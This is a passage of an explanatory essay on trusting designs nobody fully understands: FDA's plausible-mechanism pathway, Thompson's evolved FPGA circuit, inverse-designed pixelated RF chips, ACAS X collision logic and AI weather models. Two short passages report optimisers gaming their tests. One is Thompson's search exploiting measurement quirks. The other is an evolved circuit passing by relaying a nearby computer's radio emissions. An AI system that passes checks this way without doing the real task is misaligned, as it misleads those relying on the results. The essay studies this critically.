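These proxies worked partly because they were close to the cause of the disease. HIV causes AIDS, and the abnormal cells are the leukaemia, whereas extra beats may be mostly a sign of damage. The drugs' effects were also large enough to outweigh much unexpected harm. But a proxy can mislead even in HIV. In the Concorde trial, which reported in 1994, patients who took the drug zidovudine early had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but were no more likely to be alive after three years.

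A 2015 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, cited by the National Center for Health Research, an American think tank, found that many of the proxies used in cancer trials are only weakly related to survival. Prasad later became one of the FDA's most senior officials and helped write its policy on treatments that have to be justified in large part by how they work.

### The plausible mechanism framework

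Some genetic diseases are so rare that a large trial is impossible. Prasad and Makary (the FDA's commissioner at the time) proposed a way to approve treatments for these diseases in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025). Their example, according to AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025), was a newborn with a severe deficiency of the enzyme carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1. The FDA processed the application in about a week, and doctors then treated the baby with a gene-editing therapy made for that one patient.

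In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance, focused on gene editing and RNA-based drugs, that lists five criteria. The developer must identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that the treatment targets it or something close to it. There must be good records of what happens to untreated patients. The developer must also confirm that the treatment reached its target, for example that the edit took place. For traditional approval, patients must improve in their symptoms, the course of their disease or a biomarker "established to predict clinical benefit".

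Under the last criterion, a good mechanism is not enough. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the draft is neither a new pathway nor a new legal standard, although Prasad and Makary had called it a pathway. A company still needs one well-controlled study and some confirming evidence, but the study can be the first in which anyone takes the treatment, and records of untreated patients can replace a control group. The FDA also expects to require companies to collect safety data after approval.

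Mechanism matters most when a company wants to extend a treatment. Once the FDA has approved an editing product, a well-supported mechanism can justify adding versions for other mutations, including ones that no patient in the trial had. A second draft guidance, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), covers licence applications for such products and their management after approval. It came out on 27 October and was open for public comment until 27 November. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes it as a framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease. The FDA issued both documents as nonbinding drafts, and the February one was still a draft in June.

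### How far CAST counts against it

Encainide and flecainide would have done well on several of these criteria. Doctors had identified an abnormality, the drugs targeted it, and recordings confirmed that they suppressed it. The drugs would have failed the criterion that the abnormality caused the deaths. Researchers can usually be much more certain about causation when the suspected cause is a single faulty gene. The drugs should also have failed on clinical improvement, but a comparison with older patients might have hidden that.

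How much a small study can show depends mainly on how patients do without treatment. Suppose a disease kills nine in ten infants, and five treated infants all survive. If the five were typical and the treatment did nothing, the chance of all five surviving would be 1 in 100,000, so their survival is impressive evidence that the treatment works. But five randomly chosen CAST patients on encainide or flecainide had about a 65% chance of all surviving ten months, so five survivors would be almost worthless as evidence for those drugs. Relying on mechanistic reasoning and a handful of patients is therefore defensible when nearly everyone untreated does badly, but less so as the disease gets milder or more variable.

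This makes the framework's scope important. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support using the framework for treatments that suit one patient or a few. But they note that FDA leaders have repeatedly talked about using it more widely, and that the original article said it would be available for some common diseases. Their concern seems justified, since a common disease usually has enough patients for a randomised trial.

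In its *NCHR Written Comment to FDA on the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), the National Center for Health Research objects that the draft never defines how rare a disease must be, and points out that some studies may have fewer than a dozen patients. Even if none of ten patients had a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about one in four. Parents of a dying child might sensibly accept that risk, but most people with a manageable illness would not.

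The think tank also calls adding untested versions a potential "enormous loophole", because patients with different mutations may respond differently. Each mutation needs its own guide, the piece of RNA that directs the editor to a particular stretch of DNA, and a new guide could lead the editor to cut or alter the wrong place. This looks like a small change to an approved product, just as the switch from lemons to limes seemed small. The National Center for Health Research wants evidence specific to each version, starting with closely related mutations. It also wants a register of every treated patient and a follow-up study already running when the FDA grants approval.

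Gentry, Chen and Yu (2026) object to relying on a single approval decision. They argue that if doctors have to adapt a treatment for each patient, approval before sale delays access without establishing much about the next patient. They would rely more on continuous monitoring and require developers to share their data, including data on failed designs. Sharing failures would be particularly useful because each patient is a very small trial, and a developer that sees only its own cases may never notice a pattern. But without some comparison with untreated patients, monitoring could miss a harm that resembles the disease, as it could have with encainide.

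Other groups want the FDA to go further. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that some patient advocates worry the framework favours dramatic effects and would exclude treatments that slow a disease. Their concern is reasonable because slowing a fatal disease is valuable, but a modest effect is much harder to distinguish from natural variation. RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program* reports that PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, suggested including some chronic diseases for which the "scientific rationale and prior knowledge are strong". Cardiologists in 1985 could have said the same about using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and those drugs turned out to raise the death rate.

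## Circuits designed by machine search

Circuits found by machine search pass their tests, but often nobody can say why they have the form they do. This is roughly the reverse of the problem with encainide and flecainide, drugs that killed people even though doctors had a good explanation of why they should save lives. How much the lack of an explanation matters for a circuit depends largely on whether engineers can predict its behaviour in some other way.

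### A circuit that depended on its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search modelled on natural selection to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave the search 100 cells and no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, but the circuit had to measure waves about 100,000 times longer, which many people thought couldn't be done.

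Thompson (1997) explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that a string of 1,800 bits set what every cell did and which neighbours it took input from. The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then copied the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombining and slightly altering the others, favouring those with high scores. Thompson repeated this process for 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

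The search got stuck on circuits that passed their input straight to their output. These circuits were useless, but small quirks in the measuring equipment gave them a slightly positive score. Thompson had to recalibrate the scoring so that they scored zero. This is a small example of optimisation exploiting a flaw in the test.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one was still basically copying its input. By about generation 4,100, the last stray spikes had gone and the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

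Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values, keeping each change only if the circuit worked as well as before. The circuit needed only 32 cells by his count. Some cells had no path of wires to the output, yet fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

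Conventional designers avoid such effects by treating each cell as a perfect switch and following timing rules that make this nearly true. Gordon and Bentley's review *On Evolvable Hardware* explains that if designers follow these rules, the manufacturer guarantees that the design will behave the same on any chip of that type, within stated operating conditions. Thompson's search didn't follow the rules, so the guarantee didn't apply.

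The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range the chip had experienced during the search, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Moving the best circuit to another corner of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. It also did worse on a second chip of the same model, which was supposed to be interchangeable with the first.

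Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out much of the mechanism. All the logic in the circuit settles within about 20 billionths of a second after the input wave goes high, and then nothing observable happens until the wave drops. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the wave was high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips could do this. Thompson and Layzell's best guess was that some tiny stray charge builds up or drains away during the wave. They could better explain the unconnected cells, which lay next to important signal paths and seemed to adjust the delays on those paths.

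A circuit can run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour because of its own internal dynamics, and half-second tests would almost never reveal that. Thompson and Layzell could conclude from their partial explanation that this kind of failure was very unlikely, because every wave resets the whole circuit to the same state. They did not need to know how the timing worked.

### Scoring on five chips

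To address the fragility, Thompson changed the test in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) so that the search would produce circuits that tolerate different conditions. In Gordon and Bentley's account, he first listed the things that had affected the original circuit, including temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, and position on the chip. He then let the final population from the first experiment evolve further on five chips held at the extremes of these conditions.

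The circuits evolved some robustness in four cases out of five. This largely removed the dependence on a single chip, without anyone explaining how the circuit worked, because the search could no longer gain much from a quirk that only one chip had.

The circuits were still tested on only five chips. If a design works on five chips picked at random, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 45% for the failure rate among all other chips. The evidence here is weaker, because the search had optimised the circuits on those same five chips. A buyer would want to see results from chips the search had not used. Gordon and Bentley also point out that success at the extremes doesn't guarantee success at every combination of conditions in between.

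Searching in a simulator avoids dependence on a particular chip, but the resulting circuits can rely on errors in the simulator instead. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many circuits in a standard simulator but could not build them, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Adrian Stoica's group found that circuits that worked in hardware sometimes failed in simulation. The group solved this by testing some of each generation's circuits on real hardware and the rest in the simulator.

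### The Princeton wireless chips

Wireless chips contain small metal structures that filter signals, combine them, or pass them efficiently from one component to the next. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Princeton University, reports that engineers usually start from a familiar layout and adjust its dimensions, which is slow and depends on expert experience. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and IIT Madras later published a more general method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. The method starts from the desired behaviour and does not favour any particular layout.

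The method divides the available area into a grid, and each square is either metal or empty. The results look like QR codes. Even a small grid has far too many possible layouts to try them all. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) applies the same approach to circuit boards with a 15-by-15 grid, which has 2^225, or about 5 × 10^67, possible layouts.

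A conventional program can calculate how any of these layouts will behave by solving the equations of electromagnetism, but it is too slow to guide a large search. The researchers therefore run it on a sample of layouts, about 75,000 in the circuit-board work, and train a neural network to predict the results. The network takes less than a millisecond per layout. An evolutionary search much like Thompson's then proposes layouts and uses the network to score them. Engineers check promising candidates with the full physics calculation, and build and measure some of them.

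The check matters because the network was trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. A search for high scores will tend to favour layouts whose scores the network overestimates. The physics program doesn't share the network's errors, so it can expose them, much as a held-out test would.

According to The Engineer, Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The magazine reports that the method takes minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks. Sengupta added that the method sometimes produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct.

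Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, trained a network on 100,000 simulated layouts, plus rotated and mirrored copies. They used it to design a filter, on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The finished device lost less than 8% of the signal's power at frequencies up to 7 GHz and let through less than 1% beyond 9.5 GHz. These measurements agreed closely with the simulation.

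Sengupta's group has since moved on to larger parts of the chip. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites two of the group's papers from a leading chip conference. The first, from 2025, demonstrated power amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz. The second, from 2026, is on amplifiers for weak incoming signals and offers a "controllable architectural style from 'Classical' to 'Non-Intuitive'", so designers don't always have to accept a strange layout.

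Other groups have built amplifiers too. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports that a prototype with pixelated parts performed well when measured over a wide range of frequencies. The University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) describes a search that evolves a network of components without a template, then converts it into a layout that a factory can make. The researchers used this method to build a 10-watt amplifier for 3.2 to 4.3 GHz, a band used by 5G phones.

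### Predicting what a design does and explaining its form

At first, Thompson could not reliably predict from a circuit's layout what it would do, or explain what each part was for. He had to run the circuit to find out, and the result held only for that chip in those conditions.

Engineers can calculate how much signal a pixelated structure lets through without knowing why any particular square is filled. The equations of electromagnetism, which engineers have relied on for more than a century, apply to any arrangement of metal, whether a person drew it or a search found it. This makes the structures much easier to accept than a drug such as modafinil, because pharmacologists can't calculate a new molecule's effect on a patient from the laws of physics and need trials instead.

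Explanation still matters when something goes wrong. According to Zhou and Sengupta's *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026), engineers have no established method for finding the cause when a search fails or a structure's performance shifts after manufacture. They can calculate that a layout is bad, but the calculation doesn't show which squares to change.

Researchers have begun to explain these circuits after the fact. Zhou and colleagues, who built the filter, scanned a tiny glass probe across it to map the electric field. At frequencies the filter passes, the field followed a continuous metal path from input to output, as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, standing waves appeared in a pattern resembling that of a conventional coupled-line filter. The strange layout may therefore work in a fairly familiar way, although similar field patterns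 don't establish what every square does.

Zhou and Sengupta gave layouts as text to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to describe each one as an equivalent circuit, a network of ordinary components that should behave the same way. The model had no calculator or other tools. It got the main connections right in all 22, but its numbers were less reliable. For the structures designed by search, it placed features about 16% too low in frequency and identified the intended operating frequency for only three of eight.

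An explanation ought to help with repairs, so the researchers also gave the model seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 of the 324 squares and request five physics simulations. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one case, the model identified a patch of metal connected only to ground. It predicted that the metal would be useful in the signal path and changed two squares to connect it. The simulated power loss fell from about 17% to 10%, close to the model's prediction.

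Zhou and Sengupta didn't compare the model's repairs with random edits or an ordinary search given the same five simulations, so trial and error could explain much of the five successes. The first edits are better evidence that the model understood something, because it made them before seeing the results of any change. They improved all seven designs, though only two met their specifications. The repairs exist only in simulation, and each design had a single run. Even so, Sengupta's remark that humans can't understand these structures now looks too strong. People may be able to understand many of them with help, at least well enough to fix them.

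### What the calculation leaves out

Factories never reproduce a simulated layout exactly. In the filter that Zhou and colleagues built, some squares on the main signal path connect only at their corners. The squares are 0.9 mm wide and overlap by 10%, so the metal at these joins is only about 0.1 mm across. An etching error that would hardly affect a wide strip could narrow such a join considerably.

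Materials vary as well. A circuit's resonant frequencies are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the surrounding insulator's permittivity, a measure of how the insulator responds to an electric field. If the permittivity is 2% higher than expected, the frequencies drop by about 1%, or 0.4 GHz for a design at 40 GHz and 0.8 GHz at 80 GHz. The specifications Zhou and Sengupta used cover bands only 2 to 6 GHz wide, so a shift of this size could spoil performance at one edge of the band.

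Engineers can simulate such errors in advance, and a search can reward designs that tolerate them, as Thompson's did. A search can also be limited to designs that a factory can make. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes a fabricated replacement for a conventional filter whose gaps were too fine to meet the manufacturing rules. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that the college's computer-designed devices keep working well despite small manufacturing variations. That is encouraging, but how well other layouts tolerate such variations has to be established for each design.

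Ageing is harder to check, because bench measurements of a new filter don't show how it will perform after ten years of heating and cooling, and engineers calculate its electromagnetic behaviour on the assumption that the metal keeps its drawn shape. They can run accelerated ageing tests on these devices as they do on others. But if a pixelated device's performance drifts, they may not know which dimension to suspect, as they often do with a conventional part.

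The calculation also covers only the conditions someone chose. The network used to design the filter predicted behaviour at 19 frequencies between 1 and 10 GHz, so the search could not reject designs that perform badly at 12 GHz. An engineer could easily calculate the filter's behaviour at that frequency, but would have to think of doing so.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an older experiment in which the overlooked condition was an odd one, a nearby computer. The experiment is the subject of Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The researchers wanted a circuit that would generate a signal at a particular frequency, but the search produced one that picked up the computer's radio emissions and passed them to the output. It met the test without generating the signal itself. Thompson's list of conditions for his five chips included nearby electronics,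 so a test like his might have caught this if one of the chips was out of range of the computer.

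## Aircraft collision warnings computed by an optimiser

An airborne collision avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft is coming dangerously close and instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed. The standard system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that engineers wrote. Its intended successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a computer-calculated table. Engineers can use the equations of electromagnetism to predict what a pixelated circuit will do, but for ACAS X they must rely on a statistical model of pilots and air traffic, which is much easier to get wrong.

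### The rules in TCAS

The US Congress made the collision warning system TCAS compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how it works. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both numbers are small, it calculates what would happen if the pilot began to climb or descend five seconds later. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough. Engineers added many special rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft.

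Anyone with the training can read these rules, but they still had a serious fault. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed the crew of a Tupolev to climb while a controller told them to descend. They descended, and so did the crew of a Boeing 757, who were following TCAS. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Reversing the Boeing's instruction would have prevented the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, explains that this version of TCAS did not reverse its advice if two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. The same fault occurred in eight more incidents in European airspace over the next five years. European regulators gave airlines until December 2015 to fit a corrected version to all their aircraft.

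TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of them come during normal, safe procedures. This is a safety problem too, because some operators switch off the instructions during parallel approaches to avoid the interruptions.

### How the table is computed

The designers of ACAS X, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, replaced the rules with a list of states, a set of penalties and a model of what is likely to happen next. Each state combines the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time until they could collide and any advice already in force. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty. An alert carries a small one, and reversing or strengthening advice adds further penalties. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of possible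 collision to find the advice with the lowest expected total penalty in every state.

A made-up example with two states shows the method. The aircraft are either at the same height or clear of each other. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and advising the pilot to climb carries a penalty of 10. Aircraft at the same height have a 50% chance of still being there one step later without advice, and a 10% chance with advice to climb. Aircraft that are clear have a 2% chance of drifting back to the same height, with or without advice.

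With one step left and the aircraft at the same height, the expected costs are

do nothing: 0.5 × 100 = 50

climb: 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.

The table entry is therefore "climb", with a cost of 20. If the aircraft are clear, doing nothing is cheapest and costs 0.02 × 100 = 2. These two costs now take the place of the collision cost in the calculation for two steps left, again with the aircraft at the same height:

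do nothing: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11

climb: 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8.

With two steps left, waiting is better because the problem goes away by itself half the time, and the pilot can still climb if it doesn't. But if the penalty for a collision is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected penalty is 65 for waiting and 39 for climbing, so the advice changes to climbing.

The real problem can need up to 10 million states, but in 2012 Kochenderfer's group could compute a table in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. Every second in flight, ACAS X estimates where both aircraft are and how fast they are moving, looks up the penalties for the likely states, and issues the advice with the lowest penalty. It involves no randomness, so the same measurements always produce the same advice.

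### What is unexplained about it

The engineers know exactly how the table was computed. Anyone with their model and costs could recompute it and list the expected cost of each alternative for any entry. But nobody decided that a particular state should get "descend", and the table doesn't contain a reason that a pilot or controller would recognise. Each entry's cost averages over an enormous number of possible flight paths. In the terms used for drugs and scans, this is mostly ignorance of the instance, with no ignorance of derivation.

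People can sometimes work out the reason afterwards. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the advice from a highly simplified version, engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised by a notch in the region where it alerts. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the optimiser, unlike TCAS, delays the alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher, much as in the example above. This avoids committing the pilot to advice that may soon have to be reversed.

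The same plot also had an odd gap, with no alerts in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The designers had assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert had no value in the model. When they allowed for faster responses, alerts appeared there too. The delay and the gap were both optimal according to the model, so an engineer has to know something about real pilots to tell that the delay was a good idea the rule-writers had missed and that the gap came from a bad assumption.

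Early versions of the logic also assumed that all pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that pilots who behave differently can make such a system less safe, and they model pilots' responses as probabilities instead. Their change addresses the kind of pilot behaviour that defeated TCAS over Überlingen.

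### Testing on simulated traffic

Real collisions are too rare to show which system is better. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one per 100 million flight hours. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction from that rate would need roughly 35 billion flight hours with each system. At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS, and if each flew 4,000 hours a year, they would take about 350 years to fly the hours needed for one system.

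Developers therefore use encounter models. They take radar records of aircraft passing near each other, measure how often different speeds, turns and climbs occur together, and generate artificial encounters with the same statistics. They simulate each encounter with and without the warning system and count near mid-air collisions, a proxy for actual collisions. The data behind such models grew from samples of around 2,000 encounters to one of 427,367, recorded at 134 radar sites (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008).

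The usual measure is the risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. This counts collisions that the system causes as well as those it fails to prevent. In the 2012 simulations, the risk ratio was 9.0% for TCAS and 4.8% for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. (The article also gives the improvement as 54%, which appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained.) ACAS X gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but over a third more during parallel approaches, which the designers had left out of the model.

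These early figures probably overstate how well ACAS X performs. The developers had tuned it over several rounds on the same collections of encounters, so it was partly optimised to do well on them. One collection contained more than 100,000 real encounters. Because all of them had set off TCAS, replaying them could show where ACAS X removes an unnecessary alert, but not where it adds one.

Later studies tested versions much closer to the final system, called ACAS Xa. According to EUROCONTROL, American studies found a 20% safety improvement over TCAS on an encounter model and 65% fewer alerts on recorded radar tracks. A European validation in 2022 gave these results:

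| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Alerts in 12 million simulated flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that trigger an instruction | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters with less than five seconds' notice before an instruction | 71 | 104 |

The lower risk ratio applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position. The safety gain was between 16% and 24% when pilots followed their instructions, and about 47% when one pilot did not. The missing instructions in very close encounters all occurred when the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm from them. TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a warning system.

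TCAS had a risk ratio of 9.0% in the 2012 simulations and 4.9% in the European ones. That difference is larger than the one between TCAS and ACAS Xa in the European simulations. The studies presumably made different assumptions about traffic and pilots. Risk ratios are therefore useful for comparing systems within one study, but they do not reliably measure how many collisions either system prevents.

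### Retuning the advice

A table can be optimal by the optimiser's criteria and still give advice that pilots dislike. Crews may lose trust in a system that tells them to descend and then to climb two seconds later, or that sends them through the other aircraft's altitude for no obvious reason. Specialists from several organisations reviewed simulated encounters, decided which advice was unsuitable and set priorities for the next version. They had completed six rounds of review by 2012. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) treats acceptability as a design goal alongside safety.

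In one encounter, the crews of two aircraft intended to pass 500 feet apart. TCAS told one crew to descend through the other aircraft's height, then to climb instead, and then to level off. ACAS X issued only "Do not descend", which was probably what the crew meant to do anyway.

Tuning the general table was not enough for parallel approaches, so the designers added an optional extension, ACAS Xo. Pilots can use it to mark one aircraft they are deliberately flying close to. ACAS Xo then suppresses alerts about that aircraft or applies different logic to it, while normal protection continues against most others. The designers also tuned ACAS Xa to reverse its advice in situations like the one over Überlingen, as the corrected TCAS does. They had learned of that danger from accidents rather than from the optimiser.

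### Two searches for hidden faults

Random simulations rarely contain the unusual combinations of events that make a good system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), by Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes a method for finding them. A learning program controls the random events in the simulator, such as how each pilot responds and how the aircraft move, and tries to cause a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the program's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the events it chooses. This sum equals the logarithm of the probabilities' product, so the highest-scoring path to a near collision is the most probable one.

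For example, three events that each have a 1 in 10 chance give a path with probability 1 in 1,000. A path that needs one 1 in 5,000 event scores worse, even though fewer things have to go wrong. The method therefore favours plausible failures over very unlikely ones, as long as the probabilities in the model are realistic.

The researchers ran this search on ACAS X prototypes with two and three aircraft. They also ran a version that looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. This version is particularly useful because a new system can be better on average but worse in situations the old one handled well. But the search doesn't try every possibility, so, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out, finding no further failures doesn't guarantee that none exist.

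Formal verification can give a guarantee, but only under stated assumptions. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the states in which each piece of advice is safe, with a computer-checked proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their theorem in this form: if the aircraft start in a safe state and the system only issues advice that is safe in the current state, the aircraft will never collide, however many times the advice changes.

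TCAS's standard assumptions about pilots can illustrate what a safe region is. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height and need 100 feet of vertical separation when they pass. One pilot gets an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates downwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity, reaching the full rate after another 3.1 seconds and about 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet take 2.4 seconds. The instruction is therefore safe if at least 10.5 seconds remain before the aircraft pass, provided that the other aircraft stays level.

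Jeannin's group compared their regions with a version of the ACAS X table and found states where its advice conflicted with the theorem. A conflict is not always a mistake in the table, because sometimes no advice is provably safe and the optimiser has to pick the least dangerous. The comparison covers whole regions of states, including states that random simulation might never reach. It doesn't cover a pilot who ignores the advice, and the early proofs severely restricted how the other aircraft could move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes that restriction by treating the other aircraft as an opponent that can change course.

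Both groups gave their findings to the developers while the table was still changing. It is hard to trace a particular change in the final table to either search, partly because of how the developers make changes. They correct a bad entry by adjusting a cost or a probability and recomputing the table, because they can't rewrite an entry directly as they would a rule. Recomputing may also change the advice in many states where it had been fine, so every correction requires another full round of tests.

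### Approval and use

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, planned a first flight test for 2013. Its staff were to replace TCAS, the existing collision warning system, with a prototype on one aircraft and fly that aircraft in staged encounters. The test was meant to show that the software worked as it had in simulation and that crews found the alerts acceptable. No practical number of staged flights could have measured the risk of collision.

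Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the technical standard for ACAS Xa and Xo in 2018 and revised it in 2023. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS in November 2022. *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed allowing it in European airspace. Since March 2025, operators there have been able to choose either system, and an aircraft using one can coordinate its instructions with an aircraft using the other.

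ACAS Xa is approved but not yet widely used, and nearly all airliners still carry TCAS. In April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers might not have equipment ready. The ATM Master Plan's *Enhanced Airborne Collision Avoidance for Commercial Air Transport normal operations*, part of Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, gives the end of 2025 as the target for initial use and the end of 2035 for full use. As of late 2026, ACAS Xa therefore has at most about 20 months of European service, and probably much less.

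### How wrong the model could be

*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports that the collision warning system has been through billions of simulated flight hours. Running so many hours makes chance errors very small, but it doesn't help if the model leaves out something that happens in real traffic.

Suppose a share w of the collisions that would happen without any system come from a kind of encounter missing from the model, and that ACAS Xa gives no protection in them. With a risk ratio of 4.2% everywhere else, its true risk ratio is

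(1 − w) × 0.042 + w.

This reaches TCAS's 4.9% when w is about 0.7%. If TCAS handles the missing encounters as well as any others, even such a small gap in the model cancels the whole safety advantage. But if w were 10%, ACAS Xa would still remove about 86% of the risk. The evidence that it prevents most collisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents more than TCAS does. The reduction in alerts is also well supported, because researchers have checked it against recordings of real traffic.

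Monitoring in service would take many years to measure the collision rate, but it can test the model's assumptions sooner. At the historical rate, one collision is expected in 100 million flight hours. At the European study's rate of 638 alerts in 12 million hours, the same flying would produce about 5,300 alerts, which is plenty to check how quickly pilots respond and how often they disobey. ACAS Xa also sends ground stations more detail about each instruction than TCAS does, to help with monitoring and investigations.

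Monitoring of this kind has already exposed a false assumption in TCAS. In an older version, the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. Investigators found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots had done the opposite. The designers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

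## Weather forecasts from neural networks

Anyone can check a forecast of Thursday's weather on Thursday, whereas it could take centuries of flying to measure how many collisions a warning system prevents. Fast feedback on forecasts is a large part of why weather services have been able to adopt neural networks that nobody can fully explain. This feedback helps least with weather so extreme that it has few or no precedents, when people most need a good forecast.

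### Calculating the weather and learning it

A conventional forecast begins with observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Computers combine these with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere, an estimate meteorologists call the analysis. A model then uses the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs what many regard as the best model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

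ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) starts from the same analysis but doesn't solve the equations. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). It then uses that prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

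ECMWF trained the network mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Pinnington (2026) describes ERA5 as a blend of more than 50 years of observations with a physics-based model. Training adjusted the network's numbers to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. Nobody can say why the network produces a particular result, which is also true of the networks that read medical images.

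The network's forecasts also don't have to obey the laws of physics. An experimental version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from showers and thunderstorms than in total. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative amounts into zero and makes shower rain a fraction of the total. This made the rain forecasts considerably better overall, so a little knowledge of what is physically possible helped even without an explanation of how the network produces its forecasts.

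### Why the training blurs storms

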